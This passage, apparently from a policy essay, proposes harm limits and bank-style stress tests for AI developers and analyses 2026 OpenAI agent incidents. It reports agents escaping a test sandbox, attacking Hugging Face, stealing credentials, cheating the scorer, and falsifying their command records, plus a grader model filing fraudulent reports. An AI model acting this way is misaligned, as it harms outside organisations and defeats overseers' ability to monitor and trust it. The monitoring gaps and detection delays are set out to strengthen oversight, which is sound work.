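**r × D × (2^(T/D) − 1) ÷ ln 2**

If the rate started at 40 an hour and doubled every 12 hours, the 42-hour failure would produce about 7,100 harmful outputs instead of 1,680. It would reach the limit of 500 after about 9.4 hours.

A developer can gain time by reducing the rate of harmful outputs. If it had released the update to a quarter of its users first, the rate might have been 10 an hour, and the original 42-hour response would have produced only 420 harmful outputs. The developer can also gain time by partly containing the problem. Six hours at the full rate would produce 240 harmful outputs, but if the developer then cut the rate to 10 an hour, for instance by disabling one feature, it would have another 26 hours to complete the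 repair. A bank does something similar when it makes its most urgent payments by hand while its main system is down.

The calculation is simple, but nobody knows the rate of a future failure. Engineers handle a similar problem by designing for a justified worst case, such as the largest tsunami that could credibly hit a nuclear plant. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss how this might apply to AI, and warn that it may be hard to list enough events to cover the many ways a system could fail. A developer could start with the fastest failures in its own records and at other companies, then allow for its current number of users. It would still need to say which failures would exceed the limit.

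The closest existing proposal for AI concerns the time a developer has after a safeguard fails. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe an imaginary developer that gives itself one month to correct a model once tests show that risk is heading above an acceptable level. To check whether this is fast enough, they simulate a jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold because inexperienced attackers need time to complete a harmful project. The developer can therefore restrict access before that happens.

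Both periods are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month figure as arbitrary. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem. Their threshold is also a level of expected harm, so it depends on estimates of how many people will attempt an attack and how often they will succeed. But they use how quickly the harm could develop to calculate how long the developer can safely take, as a harm limit would also require.

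### What would the developer have to change?

A deadline of 12.5 hours would affect who works at night, what they monitor and what they may do without asking permission. In the invented example, the developer can't wait for complaints to accumulate over a weekend, so it needs automatic monitoring and someone to check the alerts at all hours. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays or illness.

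Monitoring has to be fast enough for the failure it is meant to catch. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI built a system to review the work of its internal coding agents within 30 minutes of the end of a session and pass suspicious cases to people. That would be quick for a ten-minute task, but if an agent did something harmful at the start of an eight-hour session, the review might not happen until eight and a half hours later. A developer with a short deadline would need to monitor long tasks while they were running, as OpenAI later did with Astra.

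Monitors can also undercount harmful outputs. If a monitor finds only 80% of them, a reported rate of 40 an hour means the true rate is 50. A failure lasting 12.5 hours would produce 625 harmful outputs, but the developer's records would show 500. The developer can estimate this error by having people review a random sample of the outputs the monitor did not flag.

Researchers have begun to measure the stages of a response separately. *AIR* (2026) describes an incident-response system for AI agents and reports how long it takes to confirm an incident, contain and repair the damage, and write a rule to prevent a repeat. The first measurement starts when an action triggers an existing rule, so the results exclude the time an unfamiliar failure might continue before anyone recognised it, which was the longest delay in the invented example.

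Delays can also occur between noticing a problem and deciding what to do. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, propose the time from detection to containment as a test of AI systems in critical infrastructure such as power grids. They divide it into detection, validation, escalation, decision, containment and confirmation. This more detailed list would help a developer see whether its staff were waiting for proof, for a manager or for a technical repair. Confirmation matters because the harm may continue after staff think they have fixed the problem.

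To decide within an hour, the developer would have to give someone on duty the authority to restrict a model without calling a meeting. AI Frontiers recommends copying financial institutions, where a named person is responsible for each type of risk. The developer could also decide in advance to restrict a feature once staff have confirmed, say, 100 harmful outputs. At 40 an hour, the model would produce that many in two and a half hours. Staff would need to know that the company wouldn't punish them for a reasonable response to a false alarm.

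A case from 2025 shows how a trigger could help. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 28 April, the company began to restore an earlier version. This kind of harm is harder to count than abusive images, and the company could not have known how many users would act on the model's advice. But before the release, it could have set a threshold for withdrawing the update, based on how often the model encouraged angry or impulsive users in a daily sample.

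To contain a failure within two hours, a developer would also need to have a safe earlier version of the system ready and to have practised switching to it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and "sometimes improvised", and calls for standard instructions, exercises and tools that can automatically restore such a version.

Faster shutdowns will also mean more unnecessary ones, which can harm people who depend on the model. A bank faces a similar choice when deciding whether to suspend a payment service it can't trust. Shelby's method helps the developer here as well as its customers. If a hospital has rehearsed working without the model, the developer can switch it off with less danger to patients. If the hospital has no working fallback, the developer may need to restrict only the harmful feature or keep an older version available.

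### Why not set a limit on risk instead?

Many industries set limits that combine the likelihood of harm with its severity. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how AI developers could set similar limits.

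| | Capability threshold | Risk threshold | Harm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A model's dangerous abilities | The likelihood and severity of harm | The most harm from one failure |
| Example | A model can help a novice make a known biological weapon | Less than a 1% chance each year of $500 million in damage | No more than 500 harmful outputs |
| Main evidence | Tests of the model | Estimates of how often harm will occur and how severe it will be | The rate of harm and the speed of the response |
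| Main weakness | It takes little account of how likely harm is | The estimates are unreliable | It ignores how often failures happen |

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, because they directly concern potential harm to people. The same capability can pose very different risks depending on how many criminals want to use it and how well society can defend itself. Risk thresholds can also measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, which helps a company spend its safety budget consistently. And if a company chooses the threshold before it assesses a model, it can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

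The risk is hard to estimate. There have been few serious AI incidents to learn from, experts understand the models poorly, and governments hold information about attackers that developers lack. A company also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which developers can test more reliably. They think that, until risk estimates improve, developers should not rely on them alone to choose capability thresholds or decide whether to release a model.

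In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that a developer set an overall risk tolerance, divide it among different dangers, and then work out how strong its safeguards must be at each level of capability to stay within it. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a cyber security test needs a certain level of protection to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They acknowledge that linking test scores to real damage is still difficult.

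Developers have been slow to adopt this approach. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that explicitly set its risk tolerance in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework zero on stating a risk tolerance, although the developer already used risk scores and could easily have said which score it considered too high. In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* still described a lack of widely accepted criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. Three months later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) listed how acceptable risk relates to actual harm as an unsolved problem.

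A harm limit, like an impact tolerance, assumes that the failure has happened, so the developer can skip the hardest estimate, which is how likely the failure is. For a jailbreak, the developer needs to know how much harm it could do per hour and how long stopping it would take. The harm per hour is still uncertain, but the developer can time its response in a drill, and an outsider can watch. Nobody can check an estimate of the annual chance of a biological attack in the same way.

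A harm limit, such as 500 people harmed in one failure, also has no baseline for the developer to adjust, so it stays the same whatever competitors release. Developers often measure instead how much risk a model adds compared with something else, such as a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if every company does this while models become more dangerous, the total risk can rise without anyone noticing.

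Because the limit leaves out probability, a developer can't use it to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Suppose one failure would harm 50,000 people and has a 1% chance of happening each year, while another would harm 500 people and happens once a year. Both have an expected harm of 500 people a year, so a risk threshold based on that average would treat them equally. A harm limit of 500 would rule out the rare failure and allow the annual one. This is sensible if a large disaster is worse than the same number of injuries spread over many years, but it could lead a developer to spend heavily on a very unlikely event and neglect a common one.

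A harm limit also doesn't reward prevention. A developer that had 20 failures a year, each harming 400 people, would stay within a limit of 500 per failure and still harm 8,000 people. Better safeguards might cut the failures to two a year, but the developer's performance against the limit would be the same. The rules for UK banks have a similar gap because they don't add up outages over the year.

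The developer could close this gap by also limiting the total harm in a year. If it set the annual limit at 1,000 people harmed and could keep each failure to 500, it could have at most two failures of that size a year. It could check both limits by counting failures and victims as they occurred, without predicting the probability of either.

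## How would the 2026 OpenAI agent incidents measure against a limit set in advance?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since published enough dates and times to compare its response with a harm limit.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that measures how well a model can attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, but it had not meant to give them internet access. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Many agents looked for ways to cheat on the test, which led them to Hugging Face.

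The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the activity. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff advise that the test does not need to stop. |
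| 5 July | After the agents overload a shared internal system, OpenAI opens a security incident and begins repairs. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber security tests. |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
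| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role. |

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials for several of its systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with the public models or datasets the company hosts. OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into four accounts on four services in total, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

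### How far outside a limit was the response?

Suppose OpenAI had set itself a 24-hour limit, starting when an agent first takes confidential data from an outside system. The first confirmed case at Hugging Face was at 4:38am UTC on 11 July, so OpenAI would have had until 4:38am on 12 July. By then the agents held many credentials, but they did not copy Hugging Face's private source code until early on 13 July. A response within 24 hours would have prevented that loss.

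With a 12-hour limit, OpenAI would have had to stop the agents about half an hour after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. That would still have been too late to protect the first stolen credentials, which were available to other agents 26 minutes after the theft.

OpenAI's alert actually came more than eight days after the first theft, and staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. Detection accounted for about 97% of that delay. Some illustrative limits show how the stages compare:

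| Stage | Time taken | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| First unapproved internet access to the alert of 19 July | 54 days | 1 day |
| First compromise of Hugging Face to that alert | 8 days | 12 hours |
| Alert to the first action to stop the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour |
| Connecting the agents to the attack to telling Hugging Face | Same day | 1 day |

OpenAI's response did not limit the harm to Hugging Face, because the attack had ended six days before the alert. Hugging Face had cut the agents off, and many of the agents' runs had also ended early on 12 July for reasons that outside investigators could not establish. A developer that counted only the final harm would be taking credit for the work of its victim's security team. Banks generally can't assume that competitors will serve their customers during an outage, and a developer should similarly plan to meet its limit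 without the victim's help.

The result also depends on when the time limit starts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which gives developers five days to report a serious cyber security breach after they become aware of it. By that measure OpenAI was quick to tell Hugging Face, although nine days had passed since the first compromise. A deadline that starts with awareness does not penalise a developer for noticing late. If a limit covered any unauthorised use of an outsider's account, it would have started no later than 13 May, when an agent in a training run used an exposed credential belonging to a Hugging Face user.

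### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI noticed signs of the problem sooner than the 54-day figure suggests, which makes its failure to act less excusable. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the ExploitGym test and found agents exchanging messages again. When OpenAI opened the July incident, the leaders responsible for the response still did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

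TSB's IT staff made a similar mistake in 2018 when they did not refer the cut in testing to their managers. A clear rule on escalation would have helped in both cases. OpenAI's staff could see that agents were using the internet without permission, without needing to understand why the agents were exchanging messages.

Banks map their services partly to find shared systems, and a similar map might also have helped OpenAI. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but many relied on the same internal system for software packages, and they left one another messages there. A map would have given OpenAI a reason to monitor that system closely, but it would not have revealed the previously unknown software flaws that the agents exploited.

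The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend by the PRA's standard, under which a bank has not restored a service until users can rely on it. By the same standard, an isolated test environment is not restored until it keeps the agents isolated. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed on 6 July. But a few failed attempts are weak evidence when thousands of agents may keep trying, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

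OpenAI could also have kept the tests suspended with less harm to the public than a bank causes when it suspends payments, because no customers were waiting for the results. The company would have lost research time and might have taken longer to learn how dangerous its models were, but it could have used the delay to look for other ways out.

### What did the outside investigation find?

At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. The agents were mainly trying to learn how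 the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on tasks they believed were impossible.

Just over 50 agents were using the main message board within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, but by the afternoon of 11 July hundreds were attacking Hugging Face. A developer that based its estimate of the rate of harm on the first evening would have greatly underestimated it.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified some of their own command records in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples they saw were small tests, apparently meant to deceive the scorer rather than human reviewers, but the investigators could not rule out having missed others. A developer that relies on such records to count the systems its agents have entered could therefore undercount the harm. It would need separate evidence, such as network logs or reports from victims.

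The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise, or the company's own inquiry and planned repairs. It therefore provides independent evidence of what the agents did, but little evidence of how well OpenAI responded. Most of the response times come from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged considering how their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, but they stood by their conclusions.

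### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an online statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data was aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). No individual's medical data was involved, so the breach would have counted as no harm under a limit on the number of patients affected.

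The more serious failure was in telling the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

- By 12 August, up to 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had documented it during a review of past training and test runs.
- On 10 September, another 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
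- The agency noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, because OpenAI had used an address for cyber security tips from the public.
- The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September and said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. If OpenAI had set itself a limit of five days from the internal record, it would have had to notify the agency by 17 August. It did so 24 days after that date. The Australian government was responsible for some of the later delay, but a developer could reduce the risk of such delays by contacting a named security officer and confirming that the message had arrived.

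Prompt notification can matter even when the first breach does little damage. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the breach for weeks before Services Australia did. Until the email arrived, OpenAI had not told the agency that its portal had a weakness that other attackers might also find. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

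### One failure or many?

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 16 October, OpenAI had published details of 19 incidents involving its agents. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, on 26 June, a model made an unauthorised payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

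OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki until after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026). In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, and that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such cases. On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

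Many of these incidents might fall within a harm limit if OpenAI counted each one separately. But several happened within a few weeks of one another, when agents in training or testing could reach outside systems and nobody stopped them in time. OpenAI could reasonably treat those as one failure that continued until it had fixed the shared weaknesses, just as it should count all the harm from one jailbreak together. Counted this way, the failure lasted for months, and a quick repair after any single incident would not have ended it.

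In the most recent case, from 6 October, an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. OpenAI disclosed this within ten days, much faster than it had disclosed most of the earlier cases, but one example is not enough to establish that its detection has improved.

### Would a limit have changed what OpenAI did?

OpenAI has since adopted something close to a time limit for decisions. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company is also clarifying who can stop a test, who can approve restarting it and who decides whether to notify affected outsiders. It is building tools to end tests automatically if nobody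 responds.

The new rule could have a substantial effect. If it had applied to the alert at 12:03pm on 19 July, staff would have had to pause the tests by 12:33pm unless they could show that the alert was false. Agents read 956 stored secrets, including security credentials, from OpenAI's own systems at 2:43pm, and staff did not begin stopping the tests until 5:37pm. However, the 30-minute limit starts only when someone receives an alert, and the rule does not specify how much harm to outsiders the response must prevent.

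A limit in a policy document would probably have changed little by itself. On 27 June, the staff on call did not know that agents would attack Hugging Face two weeks later, so they might have thought they were well within a limit on harm to outsiders. But to show in advance that it could meet a 24-hour limit, OpenAI would have needed a reliable way to detect agents on outside systems. It had software that monitored its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. Someone responsible for meeting the limit would have had a reason to find and close that gap before July.

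Better prevention would have helped Hugging Face more than even a very fast response, because the agents shared the company's credentials so soon. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and controlling software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. It also found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Removing tasks that appeared impossible, or training agents to stop when they could not complete a task, might have prevented much of the activity with little effort.

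But OpenAI had already made repairs in early July to prevent a repeat, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. The company says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, although OpenAI made the assessment in hindsight. OpenAI also received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue. An earlier warning would have protected Hugging Face only if the staff who received it had stopped the agents.

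## Could AI developers run the scenario tests that banks run?

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a rehearsal might have shown in advance that staff were likely to miss those chances. Banks run such rehearsals regularly, and an AI developer could copy most of their methods. However, banks often test whether staff notice a failure separately from whether they can recover from it, and an AI developer would have to test both together.

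### The kinds of test that banks use

A bank can rehearse a failure in a meeting room, on its live systems, or with the rest of the financial sector. More realistic tests provide better evidence, but they cost more and are more likely to cause damage.

| Test | What happens | What it tests best | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk exercise | Staff talk through an invented incident | Whether people know their roles and the plan makes sense | Nobody has to make the technology work |
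| Simulation | Staff respond to invented events as they unfold | Decisions and communication under time pressure | Real systems may fail in other ways |
| Live test | The firm switches a real service to its backup | Whether the backup works, and how long the switch takes | It could cause a real outage |
| Authorised attack | Outside testers try to break into live systems | Whether the defences hold and staff notice the attack | Testers must obey the law and avoid damage |
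| Sector-wide exercise | Many firms and the authorities respond to the same event | Coordination | It reveals little about any one firm's technology |
| Cyber stress test | Selected firms work through an attack that has already succeeded | Recovery, and the effects on other firms | Firms mostly describe what they would do |

UK regulators use the CBEST framework for authorised attacks on important financial firms. According to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*, an accredited company imitates current attackers and tries to get through the firm's defences, within legal and ethical limits. The exercise tests whether the firm can detect and respond to an attack as well as prevent one. The EU's counterpart is TIBER-EU. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts the UK's live attacks with the American focus on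 tabletop exercises.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) combines the results of 13 assessments. Some firms had poorly tuned monitoring, which made them less able to spot the early stages of an attack or data leaving their systems. Others had not separated their development systems from their live ones, or had staff who kept passwords in spreadsheets. Yet firms rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target in every area. Those ratings measured a different skill, but the contrast is a good reason to prefer a realistic attack to a questionnaire.

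A single firm can't rehearse a failure that affects the whole financial sector, so the sector holds a market-wide simulation called SIMEX every two years. FStech's *Bank of England tests UK’s resilience to major disruption* describes a two-day simulation that involved 50 regulated firms and the authorities.

### What did the 2022 and 2024 stress tests find?

A cyber stress test assumes that an attack has already succeeded. *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* (Baudino, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, explains that authorities rarely use these tests to pass or fail a firm. The method is new, and no single number captures the result the way a capital ratio does in a financial stress test. Authorities look instead at whether a firm's plans are sound and how quickly it expects to restore services.

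The Bank of England's 2022 test covered retail payments. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes a hypothetical attack in which a criminal, helped by a malicious insider, changed payees' details at two firms at once to redirect payments. In the scenario, the firms discovered the attack outside business hours. Firms took part voluntarily and worked through their response in a desk-based exercise.

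The findings concerned people at least as much as technology. The Bank urged firms to:

- review how they would make joint decisions outside business hours
- agree who could decide if the usual industry groups could not meet quickly enough
- prepare messages for the public in advance
- check that alternative payment systems could handle the extra volume
- plan other help for customers, such as emergency cash or larger overdrafts.

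The test also led the Bank's Financial Policy Committee to change its limit. The committee had wanted the financial system to complete payments by the end of the day they were due. After the test, it accepted that a rushed recovery might sometimes do more harm than a late one, and that a firm might be unable to recover until a supplier did. It now expects firms to plan how to reduce the harm in those cases. AI developers should expect their first harm limits to need similar corrections.

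The 2024 test covered the settlement of transactions between financial institutions. Firms considered a suspected cyber attack, a confirmed one and a longer one. In the Bank's letter on the findings, Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025) reported that participants had mature response and recovery plans, but that most did not fully understand the Bank's tolerance for the whole system.

Some firms chose to process no transactions during the disruption. They thought handling a few urgent ones would make the records harder to reconcile later, or that the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from putting some customers first. The FCA replied that firms should consider prioritising the payments that matter most to financial stability, and that doing so was unlikely to break its rules. The exercise exposed a misunderstanding that could have made a real crisis worse.

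Firms also realised that if they disconnected from one another during an attack, they might not be able to reconnect within their impact tolerances. They would need outside assurance that reconnecting was safe, which could take too long to get. OpenAI had the opposite problem in July 2026, when it resumed its tests after two days and the agents escaped again.

Regulators elsewhere have made the tests stricter in some respects. Denmark's supervisor told four banks and three data centres that a supplier would need about a week to repair its systems, and did not let them assume they could restore the systems themselves. The European Central Bank (ECB) tested 109 banks in 2024 and inspected 28 of them on site to check their answers.

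Some evidence suggests that this kind of scrutiny changes what banks do. *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta, Kok and colleagues, 2026) found that investment in cyber security across the ECB's banks rose by about 45% after it announced the test. Relative to the other banks, spending rose by about 80% at those that had previously invested less than their risks seemed to require. The ECB did not publish individual results or raise any bank's capital requirement because of them. However, underinvesting banks that received less attention from supervisors changed little, so the announcement alone does not seem to have been enough. The study measured spending, and a bank that spends more will not necessarily recover faster.

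For an AI developer, the main weakness of the 2022 design is that it did not examine the controls that detect an attack. Detection accounted for almost all of OpenAI's delay in the Hugging Face case. If OpenAI had copied the Bank's desk exercise, its staff would have known from the start that there was a problem, which they did not know in reality. OpenAI would also have needed a test closer to CBEST, with timing that began before anyone had noticed a problem.

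### Why the UK will test banks against frontier AI

UK authorities warned repeatedly in 2026 that AI could make cyber attacks faster and cheaper. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased the risks to financial stability. MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026) reports that the Bank told firms to act on a joint statement from May. Fitzgerald's *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (2026) reports that the following month Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, told the G20 that these risks would not respect national borders.

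Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, had said in June that the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as quoted in teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*. She thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does. If she is right, firms will sometimes have to stop an agent after it has done something harmful, and will need to know how long stopping it takes.

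The regulators published advice on AI and cyber security on 19 November. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports their view that advanced AI can let attackers exploit a software flaw within hours or days, which once took weeks or months. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. The advice, which is not binding, calls on boards to seek assurance that controls are well designed and will also work during an incident.

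AI also helps defenders. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026) points out that the same models can find weaknesses sooner and speed up the response to an attack. The Bank said in July that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

A week after that advice, the Bank said in its November *Financial Stability Report* that it plans to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. The 2026 stress test, which is still running, concerns the failure of a cloud provider. The Bank is also updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. In December, the authorities are due to rehearse coordinating their own response to several simultaneous AI-related incidents.

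The 2027 test will show how banks might cope with an AI-assisted attack. If the attackers were using a commercial model, its developer could also respond by closing their accounts, and it might recognise the attack before the banks did. A test without the developer would miss that part of the response. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* states that organisations the Bank does not regulate can join tests as observers and advisers, so a developer could take part.

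### What do AI developers test and publish now?

Most published tests of frontier models concern the model or its safeguards. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as break into a well-protected computer system. In AI red-teaming, experts try to make a model do something harmful or get past its filters. CBEST also uses red teams, but its testers attack the whole organisation, including its staff, and check whether anyone responds.

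OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra measured how often the model refused harmful requests. A rehearsal would start with a harmful request that the model had answered, and measure how long the company took to notice and stop the person who sent it.

OpenAI describes its plans for such incidents in section 2.6 of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to meet California's law and the EU code of practice. Its AI Safety Incident Response Plan includes procedures for judging an incident's severity and notifying the right internal teams. Response teams then investigate the incident's cause and extent, and contain it if necessary. Afterwards, OpenAI works on longer-term repairs and decides whether it must report the incident to the authorities.

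The section lists several ways OpenAI might learn of an incident: automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. The list is realistic, since Reuters reported on the German wiki before OpenAI confirmed what its agents had done there. But a company that learns of a failure from the press has probably lost most of the time it had to limit the harm.

Section 2.6 contains no time limits for detecting or containing an incident, and it does not mention drills. OpenAI says only that it "may" carry out a review afterwards if one is needed. Where time limits do exist, as in OpenAI's newer rule on alerts about its own agents, a developer could use drills to test whether it can meet them. A successful drill would be better evidence of that than the rule itself.

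Developers sometimes test a repair without testing their staff. Before OpenAI resumed its cyber security tests in July, it checked the barrier around the agents, but not whether anyone would notice if an agent got through.

### Four tests for an AI developer

A developer could begin with four scenarios. The pass marks in the table are illustrative, and each developer would need to replace them with figures based on its own harm limits.

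| Scenario | Starting assumption | People involved | What to measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared jailbreak | A method of bypassing the misuse filters is spreading online on a Saturday night | Monitoring staff, the manager on call, filter engineers and the communications team | Harmful answers before the repair works | No more than 500, and no simple variation still works |
| Stolen weights | An attacker has an employee's password and has begun to copy a model | Security staff, data centre operators, lawyers and government contacts | Share of the model copied, and the time taken to warn the authorities | No more than 10% copied. If a full copy escapes, a warning within 4 hours of the discovery |
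| Agent outside its instructions | An internal agent has left its test environment and entered an outsider's system | Research staff, security staff, the person who can stop the test and the system's owner | Time from first entry until every agent has stopped, and until the owner knows | 1 hour to stop the agents, and 1 day to tell the owner |
| Ability discovered after release | Outside researchers show that a released model can do something dangerous that its tests missed | Model testers, senior executives, customer support and major customers | Time to restrict the ability everywhere the developer offers the model | 24 hours, with a safe alternative for essential services |

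The developer could rehearse the jailbreak safely by choosing a harmless subject, such as recipes for an invented dish, and configuring its monitoring software to treat that subject as forbidden. The people running the exercise would then switch off the filter for a set of test accounts and ask about the dish from more and more of them. The staff on duty would see a realistic pattern of misuse, but nobody would receive dangerous information.

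Suppose the test accounts obtain 20 forbidden answers an hour at first, and the rate doubles every six hours. They will reach the limit of 500 after about 11 hours and 45 minutes. If staff take 18 hours to block the method, the total will be about 1,200. The developer should keep counting until outside testers have tried variations of the method, because a filter that blocks only one wording may make staff think too early that the incident is over.

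In the second scenario, the testers could copy a file of random numbers as large as the real model. If the file is 2 terabytes, copying it at 100 megabytes a second takes 33 minutes for the first 10% and about five and a half hours for the whole file. At 1 megabyte a second, the first 10% takes more than two days, but the transfer is easier to hide among ordinary traffic. The developer needs to test both speeds. It should also add up the data copied across all attempts, since a thief could take 9% of the model at a time.

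A second exercise would start with the news that a criminal is offering a complete copy of one of the developer's models for sale. The developer can't get the model back. The exercise would show whether staff could work out which model had been copied, what it could do and whom to warn. A fast warning might reduce the harm, but the developer should not record the result as a successful recovery.

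For the agent test, the developer could build a decoy company with its own servers and passwords, and ask human testers to play the agent. The staff on duty would receive an ambiguous alert like the one OpenAI's staff received on 27 June. The developer should use the decoy's own logs to count the systems entered, because some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their command records.

The one-hour pass mark is demanding because OpenAI's current rule allows 30 minutes for an alert to reach staff and another 30 for them to judge it, which leaves no time to stop the agents. Stopping the agents within an hour would still have been too late to protect the first credentials stolen from Hugging Face. To prevent such a theft, a developer would probably need software that stops the agents without waiting for a person. A developer should also fail the test if its staff restart the agents before outside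 testers have checked the repaired environment.

The last scenario tests executives' willingness to act before the facts are clear more than their speed. OpenAI treats the result of one round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because new tools and techniques may reveal more. In the drill, the researchers' evidence should be good but incomplete, and some of the company's experts should argue that it is wrong. The executives pass if they impose a temporary restriction while the experts still disagree.

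The developer's staff also have to restrict the model everywhere people can use it. They might remove the ability from the company's own app within an hour but forget that customers can still use it through a cloud provider or an older version. A company that has published the model's weights would fail this test, since it can't restrict copies on other people's computers. After restricting the model, the staff should search records of its use since release, because somebody may have found the ability before the researchers did. A hospital that relies on the model would also take part, to find out whether it could switch to a safe alternative.

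### Can a developer rely on the results?

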